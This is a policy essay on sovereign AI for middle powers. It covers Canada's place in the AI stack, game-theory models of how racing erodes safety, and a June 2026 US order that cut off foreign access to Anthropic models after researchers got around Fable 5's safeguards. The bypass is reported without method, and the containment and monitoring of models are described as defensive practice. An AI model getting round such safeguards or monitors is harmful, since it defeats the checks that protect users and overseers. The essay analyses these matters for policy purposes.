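# Sovereign AI and the pressure to match US and Chinese speed: the trade-off between speed and safety

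## What sovereign AI means and where most countries stand

Sovereign AI is a country's ability to develop, run or govern artificial intelligence under its own control. Dozens of governments now have strategies for it, but they define it differently. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) defines it as the ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with national interests. The European Union speaks of the ability "to develop, control and scale" critical technologies, according to the South China Morning Post's *EU tech sovereignty may be illusion*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the term ill-defined, since some governments want the whole chain of hardware and software while others would settle for a language model trained on domestic data. Knowing that a country has sovereign AI is therefore of very little use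 without knowing which part of the technology it controls and how firmly.

Most of these governments lead middle powers, countries that cannot match the United States or China in AI but can influence how AI is built, used or governed. Many of them believe they must move as fast as the United States and China. That belief matters for safety because one way to move faster is to test less. How fast a country needs to move depends on what it is trying to control.

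### The AI stack, with Canada as the example

AI depends on energy, chips, data centres, data, models, applications and skilled people, which policy writers call the layers of the AI stack. Canada is a useful example because its ministers reviewed the country's position on each layer in *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in June 2026.

Control over energy means being able to power data centres without a neighbour's permission. Canada does well here because its grid is among the cleanest in the world and its cold climate makes cooling cheaper. But little power is available for large data centres today, and the government expects the country to need twice its current electricity infrastructure by 2050.

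Chips are Canada's weakest layer. Training and running AI models takes specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and almost all the factories that make them are abroad. Full control would mean designing and manufacturing the chips. A country that buys chips keeps the ones it has, but a foreign government can block further shipments. The Biden administration's "diffusion rule" of January 2025 capped the number of American chips most countries could receive, as Frazier explained in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (2025). The Trump administration revoked it in May 2025. Stockpiling helps only briefly because the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, a country that held 1% of it and then bought nothing for a year would be left with about 0.3%.

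A country can host a data centre without having sole legal control over the data in it. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data stored abroad, including data in an Ontario data centre if an American company runs it. Chatham House cites a Canadian government white paper of November 2025 that warned of this kind of foreign legal claim. The government calls Canada's own computing capacity "nascent", especially in the cloud, where customers rent computing power over the internet. The Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* reports that Canadian researchers train models on foreign cloud platforms and that organisations often store sensitive data in foreign jurisdictions. The government plans a large public supercomputer by 2031.

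*Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) distinguishes data localisation from data sovereignty. Localisation requires data to be stored on servers inside the country. Under data sovereignty, the country also controls the machines that process the data and decides who may use them. Canada has rich records in health care, energy and farming, but localisation alone would leave a foreign cloud company in charge of processing them.

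A model is the trained program itself. A country that trains one at home can still lose the use of it if the model runs on a foreign cloud. Updates can also bring in foreign components later, which is why Singh and Sengupta treat sovereignty as continuing maintenance. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, let a country run and alter a model it did not train. Canada has its own developer, Cohere, and the government describes the country as home to "one of only a handful of frontier model companies in the world". Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The description looks generous, since Stanford HAI credits Canada with just one "notable" model in 2025, and "notable" is a looser category than "frontier".

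Applications are the products people use, and control over them depends on whether the maker can replace the model they run on. A legal or customer-service program that works with only one foreign company's model stops working when that company's service stops. Canada has successful application firms, but only 12% of its businesses used AI to produce goods or services between mid-2024 and mid-2025.

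Sovereignty at this layer depends on whether skilled people stay, since no government can own them. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, whose ideas underlie today's AI systems, all did important work in Canada. Yet the Canadian government concedes that "too much Canadian innovation is captured and scaled elsewhere."

### Strong sovereignty, weak sovereignty and agency

Frazier calls a country's AI sovereignty strong when every layer of the AI stack is domestic, and weak when trusted allies hold some of the layers. Canada's is weak because it depends on others for chips and much of its cloud, though it is close to self-sufficient in energy and research. In April 2025, Frazier expected countries to move from weak to strong sovereignty because they would come to see any dependence as intolerable.

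Most governments have not sought control of the full AI stack. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) says Britain "will not seek to replicate every part of global supply chains". Blakes' *Canada's AI for All Strategy* summarises Canada's approach as "build-partner-buy". South Korea is the main exception among middle powers, since its lead strategist has called for full-stack control. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) judges that goal infeasible for almost any country and recommends "managed interdependence", which means spreading dependence over several suppliers and partners. Its publisher, the Brookings Institution, receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC, all of which gain if countries keep buying from them. But Chatham House reaches the same conclusion about self-sufficiency, and the figures on chips support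 it.

AI agency, as distinct from AI sovereignty, is the ability to act on one's own choices, whoever owns the equipment. Anthony (2025) uses Singapore as an example in *On the Path to AI Sovereignty, AI Agency Offers a Shortcut*. Singapore's government found that commercial models served English speakers better than speakers of Southeast Asian languages, so it focused on data and training expertise for a regional model and accepted training it in data centres abroad. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) adds two practical conditions for agency: portability (being able to move work to another supplier) and bargaining power.

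A country whose only cloud supplier is a close ally has weak sovereignty in Frazier's sense, but it has little agency if the ally needs nothing from it. Agency also requires a country to know what it has bought. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest article for the British trade body techUK, argues that the decisive question is whether a country can evaluate a system under real operating conditions. A government that cannot do so has to rely on the supplier's account of what the system does.

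### How much the United States and China hold

*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving about 18% for all other countries combined. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025. The figures for China are less certain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, but this excludes smuggled chips, which by the group's median estimate could make up about a third of China's computing power.

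Spending follows the same pattern. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Brookings points out that the Chinese figure excludes much state-directed funding. The same five American companies may spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI. Canada's entire strategy has a budget of C$2.3 billion, or about US$1.6 billion.

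China is much closer to the United States in models than in computing power. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea; Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. According to its AI Index, the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in performance. So a country can come near the frontier with far less computing power than the leader, though China still has many times as much as any middle power.

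Neither the United States nor China has strong sovereignty. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip, including those that American companies design. The American industry also depends on Europe, Japan and South Korea for lithography systems (the machines that print circuits on silicon), wafers and memory. China is more exposed. Tanner and colleagues rank it as a leader in every layer, but they base their ranking for computing hardware on chip design, and a designer still needs a factory that can make its chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could drop to around 1% by 2028.

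### Why governments want control, and which aims need a frontier model

Governments give four main reasons for wanting sovereign AI: security, economic value, language and culture, and fear of dependence. These reasons call for quite different things, and only some require a frontier model.

Supporting a country's language and culture is the least demanding goal of sovereign AI. Singapore has invested more than $50 million in its regional language model, and Taiwan began its own with about $7.4 million. A small national model may write worse Thai or Malay than a frontier model, but it can still be enough for a government that wants a model it can inspect, correct and fit to local law.

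Most of AI's economic value comes from using it. Canada's government expects AI to add nearly $200 billion in output, and plans to achieve this by raising business adoption from 12% to 60% by 2034. Firms can adopt models made elsewhere. Britain hopes to earn money from chip design, which does not require a British frontier model either. Some industries will want the best model available, and GovInsider's *Sovereignty in the age of AI* argues that being shut out of advanced models is itself a strategic weakness, because countries that cannot use them risk falling behind in productivity. This is a reason to secure access, which a country can buy. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* sees a tension between building at home and using the best systems from abroad, and says no state can maximise both and also keep its policy coherent.

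Some security needs require a more advanced model than others. To keep military or medical data away from a foreign power, a country needs its own data centres and a competent model that runs inside them, though not necessarily the newest one. Defending against an attacker who has a frontier model is harder, because a weaker system may miss what a stronger one can do. Even so, Chatham House found that only the United States and China seek to dominate the frontier. Middle powers tend to focus on particular uses of AI.

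Of the motives for sovereign AI, fear of dependence is the most expensive to address. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, has warned that AI "could be weaponised against us" if the country keeps relying on technology it does not own. The concern is cut-off risk, the chance that a foreign government or company withdraws a model, chip or cloud service, as happened in June 2026 when a US directive led Anthropic to suspend two of its models. A modest national model would keep a tax office or a hospital booking system running during a cut-off, but it could not replace abilities that only the withdrawn model had. How much a country would lose depends on the frontier gap, the difference between the best model in existence and the best one it can obtain or build without the leader's permission. The leaders keep improving their models, so a country that wants to hold the gap constant has to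 improve its own at the same pace. Much of the pressure to match American and Chinese speed comes from this fear of dependence, and relatively little comes from language, public services or ordinary business use.

### What safety work consists of and what it costs

Plans for sovereign AI can leave out safety without anyone deciding to. Singh and Sengupta, who work at the consultancy Accenture, model a government that divides a fixed budget among data, computing power, models and the adaptation of AI to national values. Each brings diminishing returns. Spending *x* on data yields a capacity *D* = 1 − e^(−*ax*), where *a* measures how well the country turns money into results, and computing capacity *C* follows the same form. Control over models also gets a bonus of θ*DC*, where θ sets how strongly data and computing reinforce each other. With θ at 0.5, a country with rich data (*D* = 0.8)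 and little computing capacity (*C* = 0.1) gets a bonus of only 0.04, and raising *C* to 0.6 lifts it to 0.24. The government then weighs sovereignty against the benefits and risks of openness. The model has no term for safety, so any money moved to testing counts as a loss.

A developer has five main tasks, which require different resources. Testing before release mainly takes calendar time. Specialists try to get the model to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and watch how it behaves when it carries out long tasks by itself. They need a nearly finished model, and if they find a serious problem, the developer has to retrain it and they have to test it again. Long tasks also take a lot of computing power, because testers must repeat each one many times to get a reliable result.

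Safeguards are the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful acts. The developer pays for the training once per model, but a filter that checks every request and answer uses computing power for as long as the service runs. The filter also sometimes blocks a legitimate user, such as a biologist with an ordinary question, who may then go to a competitor.

Containment means keeping an AI system from reaching outside systems while it is being tested. Engineers have to cut the test environment off from the internet and build imitations of the websites and software the model would otherwise use. This work is slow, and engineers face a constant temptation to leave a connection open because it makes the test easier to run or more realistic.

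Security protects the model's parameters from theft and the developer's systems from intruders. It requires specialised staff and equipment, and it slows research because fewer people can access the model and each must pass more checks. A developer that publishes its parameters doesn't need to protect them from theft, but it can no longer withdraw the model or make others keep its filters.

Monitoring continues after testing ends. The developer records what the model does, often has a second model read the records, and pays people to follow up on alarms. These costs grow with use. Monitoring should also cover internal deployment, the developer's use of its own model before or without public release, because there are no customers to report problems.

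Some of these costs are about the same for a small developer as for a large one. A thorough test of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons needs the same experts for a million users as for a billion, so it takes a larger share of a national laboratory's budget than of Google's. A state can do part of this work through an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models. Canada has one and has promised to expand its capacity for evaluations (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All*, 2026).

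The Canadian government denies that safety and speed conflict. It says trust "is not a brake on innovation" and that a country that protects its people can move faster. This is plausible for adoption, because people are slow to take up what they distrust, and Canada came 42nd of 47 countries in a survey of trust in AI. But public trust doesn't shorten the weeks a developer spends on tests while a rival releases its next model.

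## Why racing can reduce safety: a model with numbers

How much testing a developer gives up depends on how close its rival is and how much it minds losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses these two factors to model race pressure, the incentive to spend less time or money on safety because a rival may get ahead. The model is simple enough to work by hand.

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which stays fixed during the race, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so any increase in safety slows a team by the same amount. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

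A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a safe AI gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the winner. If *e* = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* = 1, a rival's safe success is as bad for it as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

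### How a lead turns into safety

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants as much safety as it can get, because its payoff from winning is its chance of avoiding a disaster. But if it is too careful, the follower will overtake it.

When the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower has to make up the whole lead by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. A winner's payoff equals its safety level, so overtaking is worth almost *s* − Δ to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), which is the chance that the leader's AI is safe multiplied by what a rival's safe AI is worth. Overtaking therefore pays when

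*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can safely go up to Δ/*e* and no further. If Δ/*e* is more than 1, it chooses complete safety.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win with just under 0.3, and would prefer a nearly 30% chance of success to the zero it gets by losing. The leader would have to cut its safety in reply, but the follower could still win by going lower if the leader chose 0.4 or 0.3. The leader can stop cutting at 0.2, because the follower could then only draw level, and only by dropping all precautions and making a disaster certain.

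If enmity is halved to 0.5 and the lead stays the same, the leader's safety rises to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60%. The follower could still overtake by cutting its safety to just below 0.2, but that would be worth slightly less to it than conceding, which is worth 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5). If the lead is then also halved, to 0.1, the leader's safety drops back to 0.2 and the risk returns to 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule, Δ/*e* with a maximum of 1, and apply it to any number of teams, since only the second-ranked team limits the leader. The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured Δ or *e* for the United States and China. A lead of 0.2 means a head start worth as much as cutting safety by 0.2. The useful result is that a leader is more careful when it is further ahead and when its rival minds losing less.

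### More teams and more information

To calculate an overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters a lot and a team gains little by cutting safety. With *n* teams, the best is ahead of the second by μ/(*n* + 1) on average. If μ is 0.6, the average lead is 0.2 with two teams and 0.1 with five. For two teams, the paper's formula then gives a risk of 80% at an enmity of 1 and 60% at 0.5, the same as in the worked examples.

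They also vary what the teams know. The table applies their formulas to μ = 0.6.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability, even its own | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 40% | 73% | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 88% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 76% | 83% | 80% |

Extra teams raise the risk in every column here. An exception occurs at higher values of μ when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then cut safety, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. A more recent model is consistent with the main result. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

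Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing, because a team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety. It would be a mistake to treat this as advice to keep everything secret.

Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain in this model, according to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

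### A third country that cannot win

Suppose the United States leads China by 0.2 and a third country by 0.5, and every enmity is 0.5. The American safety level is then 0.4. The third country would finish 0.1 behind even if it took no precautions, so it gains nothing by skipping them. Its expected payoff is 0.2, because the American AI has a 40% chance of being safe and is worth 0.5 to the third country if it is.

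Now suppose the third country spends heavily and gets to within 0.1 of the United States. It replaces China as the rival that limits how much safety the United States chooses, and US safety falls to 0.2. The risk of disaster rises from 60% to 80%, and the third country's expected payoff halves to 0.1. This result depends on how hostile the third country is. If its enmity towards the United States were only 0.1, it would not be tempted to overtake even if the United States chose complete safety, so China would still be the rival limiting US safety.

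In the model, then, a country in this position has no reason to rush. Yet many such countries feel pressure to do so. One explanation is that they care about more than first place, whereas in the model a team that comes last gets as much as one that comes second. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares AI with combat aircraft. A country that buys its jets abroad always relies on a foreign partner, and a large fleet of old aircraft does badly against a smaller fleet of new ones. The paper proposes measuring a country's AI power partly by how many of the newest generation of frontier models it has. By that measure, a country that stands still gets weaker whenever another country releases a better model. The comparison fits defence better than everyday uses of AI, but it explains why military weakness and the risk of being cut off by a foreign supplier can push a country to hurry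 even when it has no chance of winning.

Followers also compete with each other. A national developer that will never catch OpenAI can still lose customers, investors and government contracts to another follower, and releasing a model a month earlier may decide who gets them. These smaller prizes can give a distant team a reason to skip safety work, which it would not have if only first place mattered.

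Some of the pressure on governments may come from a mistaken belief that they are in a race, which may lead them to loosen their rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that technology companies play up the race because they profit from light oversight, and that politicians are receptive because people tend to see competition as more zero-sum than it is.

### When a country that is behind cuts corners

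*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) changes the result by letting states wait and letting a state that is behind win. In the model, two states learn about a dangerous technology over time, partly by chance, so the one behind may catch up. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

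A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, waits. This agrees with the earlier result for a third country. A more hostile state that is behind but has a real chance of winning deploys a system it barely understands, because it expects to lose if it waits. The leader may then deploy early too, to end the race before its rival causes a disaster.

If the state that is behind catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, which lowers the risk. A close race can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader. In the Armstrong model, by contrast, a smaller lead never makes the leader safer when capabilities are public. Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level have too much to lose by cheating, and those far behind have given up, but one who is slightly behind may see cheating as the only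 chance to win.

This means the most dangerous time for a middle power could be partway through catching up, when it is good enough to gamble but not yet good enough to compete safely. Its hostility matters as much as its position. The authors think Britain would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to catch up with an American weapon, while Russia might. They are also cautious about outside countries helping one great power catch up or helping the other pull away. Reducing the hostility between the two may work better, since in their model more hostility never lowers the risk.

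Their other unexpected result is that making a dangerous technology somewhat safer can increase the total risk, because states that had held back may now decide to use it. This is more likely when enmity is low, because bitter enemies may already be using the dangerous version, in which case any improvement helps. Once a technology is safe enough, further improvements always reduce the risk. The result justifies being careful about announcing half-finished solutions, but it is a poor reason to do less safety research.

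### One winner, a lasting lead and costly safety

In the Armstrong model, the race ends with the first powerful AI, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. So far, though, several companies have been near the frontier at once, and a company that loses one round can compete in the next. This makes losing less serious, which has the same effect as lower enmity. But the losers also release their AI systems, so a country that is far behind and skips its tests may cause real harm without affecting the race. The model leaves out this risk.

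A single winner is more plausible if AI begins to improve itself quickly. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take seriously the possibility that such rapid improvement could give one state a decisive advantage, though they stress that this is very uncertain. A government that believes one state could gain such an advantage will treat second place as a catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyzes an extreme case in which the players race no matter how large the shared disaster would be.

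The model also fixes the lead before the race starts. Abiri calls the belief that a burst of speed can produce a lasting advantage the "durable lead assumption" and argues that the evidence is against it. On a public ranking based on which of two answers users prefer, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. Abiri attributes this to knowledge spreading through published models and researchers who change jobs, and to rapidly falling costs. The price of running a model of a given quality dropped 280-fold in about two years.

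Test scores can exaggerate this kind of convergence, because two models that both get nearly everything right must have similar scores. Measuring the gap in time partly avoids this problem. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American, but the United States kept its lead only by continuing to advance. The gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones was smaller, averaging four months in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. Seven months is a short time to build a safety regime. It could matter much more if AI systems were doing most of the research, since the leader might then make years of ordinary progress in that time.

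A small change to the model makes it easier to test the assumption that safety always reduces speed. Let *k* be the speed a team loses for each unit of safety, so its score is *c* − *ks*. The same steps as before give the leader a safety level of Δ/(*ke*). With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, halving *k* from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers the risk from 80% to 60%. Halving enmity would have the same effect in this model, but a government can reduce *k* without a rival's consent.

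Abiri gives examples of oversight coming with more speed. IBM reported that new standards for recording where data came from cut by 58% the time it needed to clear outside data for use. Britain's financial regulator let firms test new products under supervision, which cut the time they needed for authorisation by 40%. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Abiri also gives a counterexample, the Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010, which added over $50 billion a year to banks' costs and hit small banks hardest.

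Most of these cases come from other industries, and they mainly show that a well-run regulator is faster than a slow one. A drug company would still reach the market sooner with no review at all. IBM's case is the closest to AI development, but it concerns paperwork on data, and the claim comes from IBM itself. In a more direct comparison from Chinese AI, a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months, but most leading Chinese models got through in weeks once the documents were standardised. Good administration can make *k* much smaller, but probably not zero, because testing a model for dangerous abilities takes time however well the regulator works. Rendall and colleagues hold that building very advanced AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely.

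### The case for racing to buy time

The best argument for racing follows from the formula, in which a larger lead allows more safety. At an enmity of 1, raising the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the risk from 80% to 60%. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in June 2024. He wanted the United States to build a "healthy lead" and then give up part of it to make AI safe, while using its strong position to set up an international safety regime. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race? (2026)* also distinguishes a leader that is able to pause from a follower that is tempted to cut corners on safety.

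The argument holds only if the leader uses its lead to improve safety. In the Armstrong model it always does, because the model includes no other use for a lead. A real government could use the time to gain military power, and a company could use it to win customers. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would choose safety, since it has declared "global AI dominance" as its aim and shown little concern about whether a superintelligent system would follow human intentions. They add that an American monopoly on such a system could help a dictator in the United States.

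Even a leader willing to pause may not be able to pause for long. With a lead of about seven months, a seven-month pause would use up all of it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes one possible pattern in which the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. The follower races whenever it is behind. The model also has an equilibrium in which both firms keep racing, and faster safety research doesn't remove it, even when safety advances almost as fast as AI can.

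Racing can also make the rival more hostile. Suppose an American push increases the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.75. The leader's safety is 0.4 in both cases, so the push has not improved it. Rendall and colleagues think this danger is real because China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, at least in public, and might start if it became convinced that the United States was. They also point out that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China to accept American terms, or to be defeated with acceptable losses, without first attacking to prevent an American victory. Public behaviour is limited evidence of what China is doing in secret, but if China is not yet racing, a policy that assumes it is could help push it to start.

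Abiri objects that building a system first doesn't guarantee keeping control of it. Others can steal or copy a model and remove its safeguards, so unsafe versions may soon follow a safe first system. This is a strong reply to anyone who expects a lead to last, but it also weakens the case for slowing down alone. If rivals are only months behind, they will soon build what the leader chose not to.

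Supporters of racing also say researchers need the most advanced models to learn how to make them safe. Abiri answers that researchers already have full access to models with serious faults and still struggle to fix them, and that rules can allow research while delaying release. The precedent is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had paused some work on recombinant DNA agreed on safety levels for continuing it. Supporters are right that some faults appear only in more capable models. That justifies building such a model for study under tight containment, which is a much smaller step than racing to release it.

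Rendall and colleagues would rather the United States share what it learns about safety, as it did in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country gains from a rival losing control of its AI. But sharing also carries the risk that Stafford and colleagues identified, because a partial safety fix could persuade a cautious rival to deploy a system it had been holding back.

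## The June 2026 withdrawal of American models from foreign users

In the models of AI racing, a developer that takes precautions slows itself down. In June 2026, customers around the world bore the effects instead, when the US government acted on a security concern and an American company switched off its two best AI models. Until then, being cut off had been a risk governments planned for rather than something they had experienced.

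### From wider access to a shutdown

The American company Anthropic's Claude Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic shared it only with selected organisations, for defensive use, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Less than two weeks before the cut-off, it extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, as Winter-Levy and colleagues recount in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026). The European Union received an offer in early June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

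On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to a Lawfare analysis of October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

Anthropic released a newer model in two versions on 9 June. Mythos 5, which had few safeguards, went to trusted partners, while Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, was available to everyone. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House on 11 June, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. Officials spent about a day trying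 to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

Anthropic received the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It required the company to obtain a licence before supplying either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Dong Jing (2026), relaying Bloomberg's copy of the letter in the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, reports that the requirement applied until further notice and carried civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, while its older models kept working.

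*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how businesses that had built the two models into their daily work stopped mid-task. Buying through a large cloud company gave no protection, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic and applied wherever its models ran.

The government eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to a letter quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). The exemption covered a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 took longer to return abroad. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored it only to a set of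 American organisations and was still discussing its international partners with the government, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

OpenAI faced a similar but milder restriction. The government asked it to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, as Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), while Winter-Levy and colleagues write that the government "barred" a public release. The government later lifted this restriction too. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) asks how voluntary the new pre-release review can be when the government has just shown what it may do to a company that resists. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have since let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems.

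### How export law reached a running model

American export controls require companies to get permission before they send sensitive goods or technology abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the main system under a 2018 law. New rules usually go through public comment, but the bureau can avoid this by sending a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Before June 2026 the bureau had used these letters mostly to stop chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching China. The "deemed export" rule treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which is how the controls came to cover foreign engineers in Anthropic's own offices.

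The government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The closest precedent was the Biden administration's diffusion rule, which capped chip exports and restricted exports of the parameters, or weights, of the most advanced closed models. Exporting the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have required a licence, which the bureau would have refused by default (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, 2025). Eighteen close allies received preferential treatment. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the rule as a compromise between keeping control of powerful systems, promoting American exports and using those exports as leverage over undecided countries.

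The Trump administration revoked the rule before its main obligations took effect and didn't replace it. Many allies had disliked the rule, especially those outside the top group, but it at least included a published threshold and a list of countries. In June 2026, a foreign government could not predict which models it might lose or whether its alliance with Washington would make any difference.

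Lawyers mainly question whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The weights stay on servers run by or for the company, and the customer sends and receives text. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and that in 2016 it said potential access to a technology is not the same as releasing it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it.

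The government could respond by pointing to distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies. If users can extract a model's abilities this way, access starts to look like a transfer of technology. Harvard Law Review counters that a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover that version. Rozenshtein suggests another theory, in which an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack would itself be controlled technology. This theory fits the worry about hacking better, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models and didn't mention particular answers.

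The letter also cited a regulation on military intelligence in a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but applied the restriction to all foreigners. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told Congress that other agencies had not conducted a review and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. But a good legal argument offers little protection to a foreign hospital or ministry, because the models disappeared within hours and a lawsuit takes months.

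### The officials' account and the company's

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest official explanation. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the bypass, and that Anthropic had refused the government's request to fix the problem or withdraw Fable. He also said the bypass could make the model usable as a cyber weapon, and accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Other officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of "begging", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Suspected Chinese access may have been a further motive. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one unnamed person who said the White House also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to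 Mythos.

Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow bypass that had turned up a few minor, already known weaknesses. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had provided evidence only verbally. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material and found that several weaker ones could identify the same weaknesses. In one case Fable had also shown how an attacker could exploit a weakness, and every model Anthropic tried, including a Chinese one, could do the same. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a flaw of this size, no frontier developer could release anything.

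Most of the evidence on how serious the bypass was comes from Anthropic, which had a product with hundreds of millions of users to defend. But competitors and government laboratories could easily check its claim about other models. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that Fable's safeguards were extremely strong. On the narrow question of what the Amazon researchers found, Anthropic has the better case.

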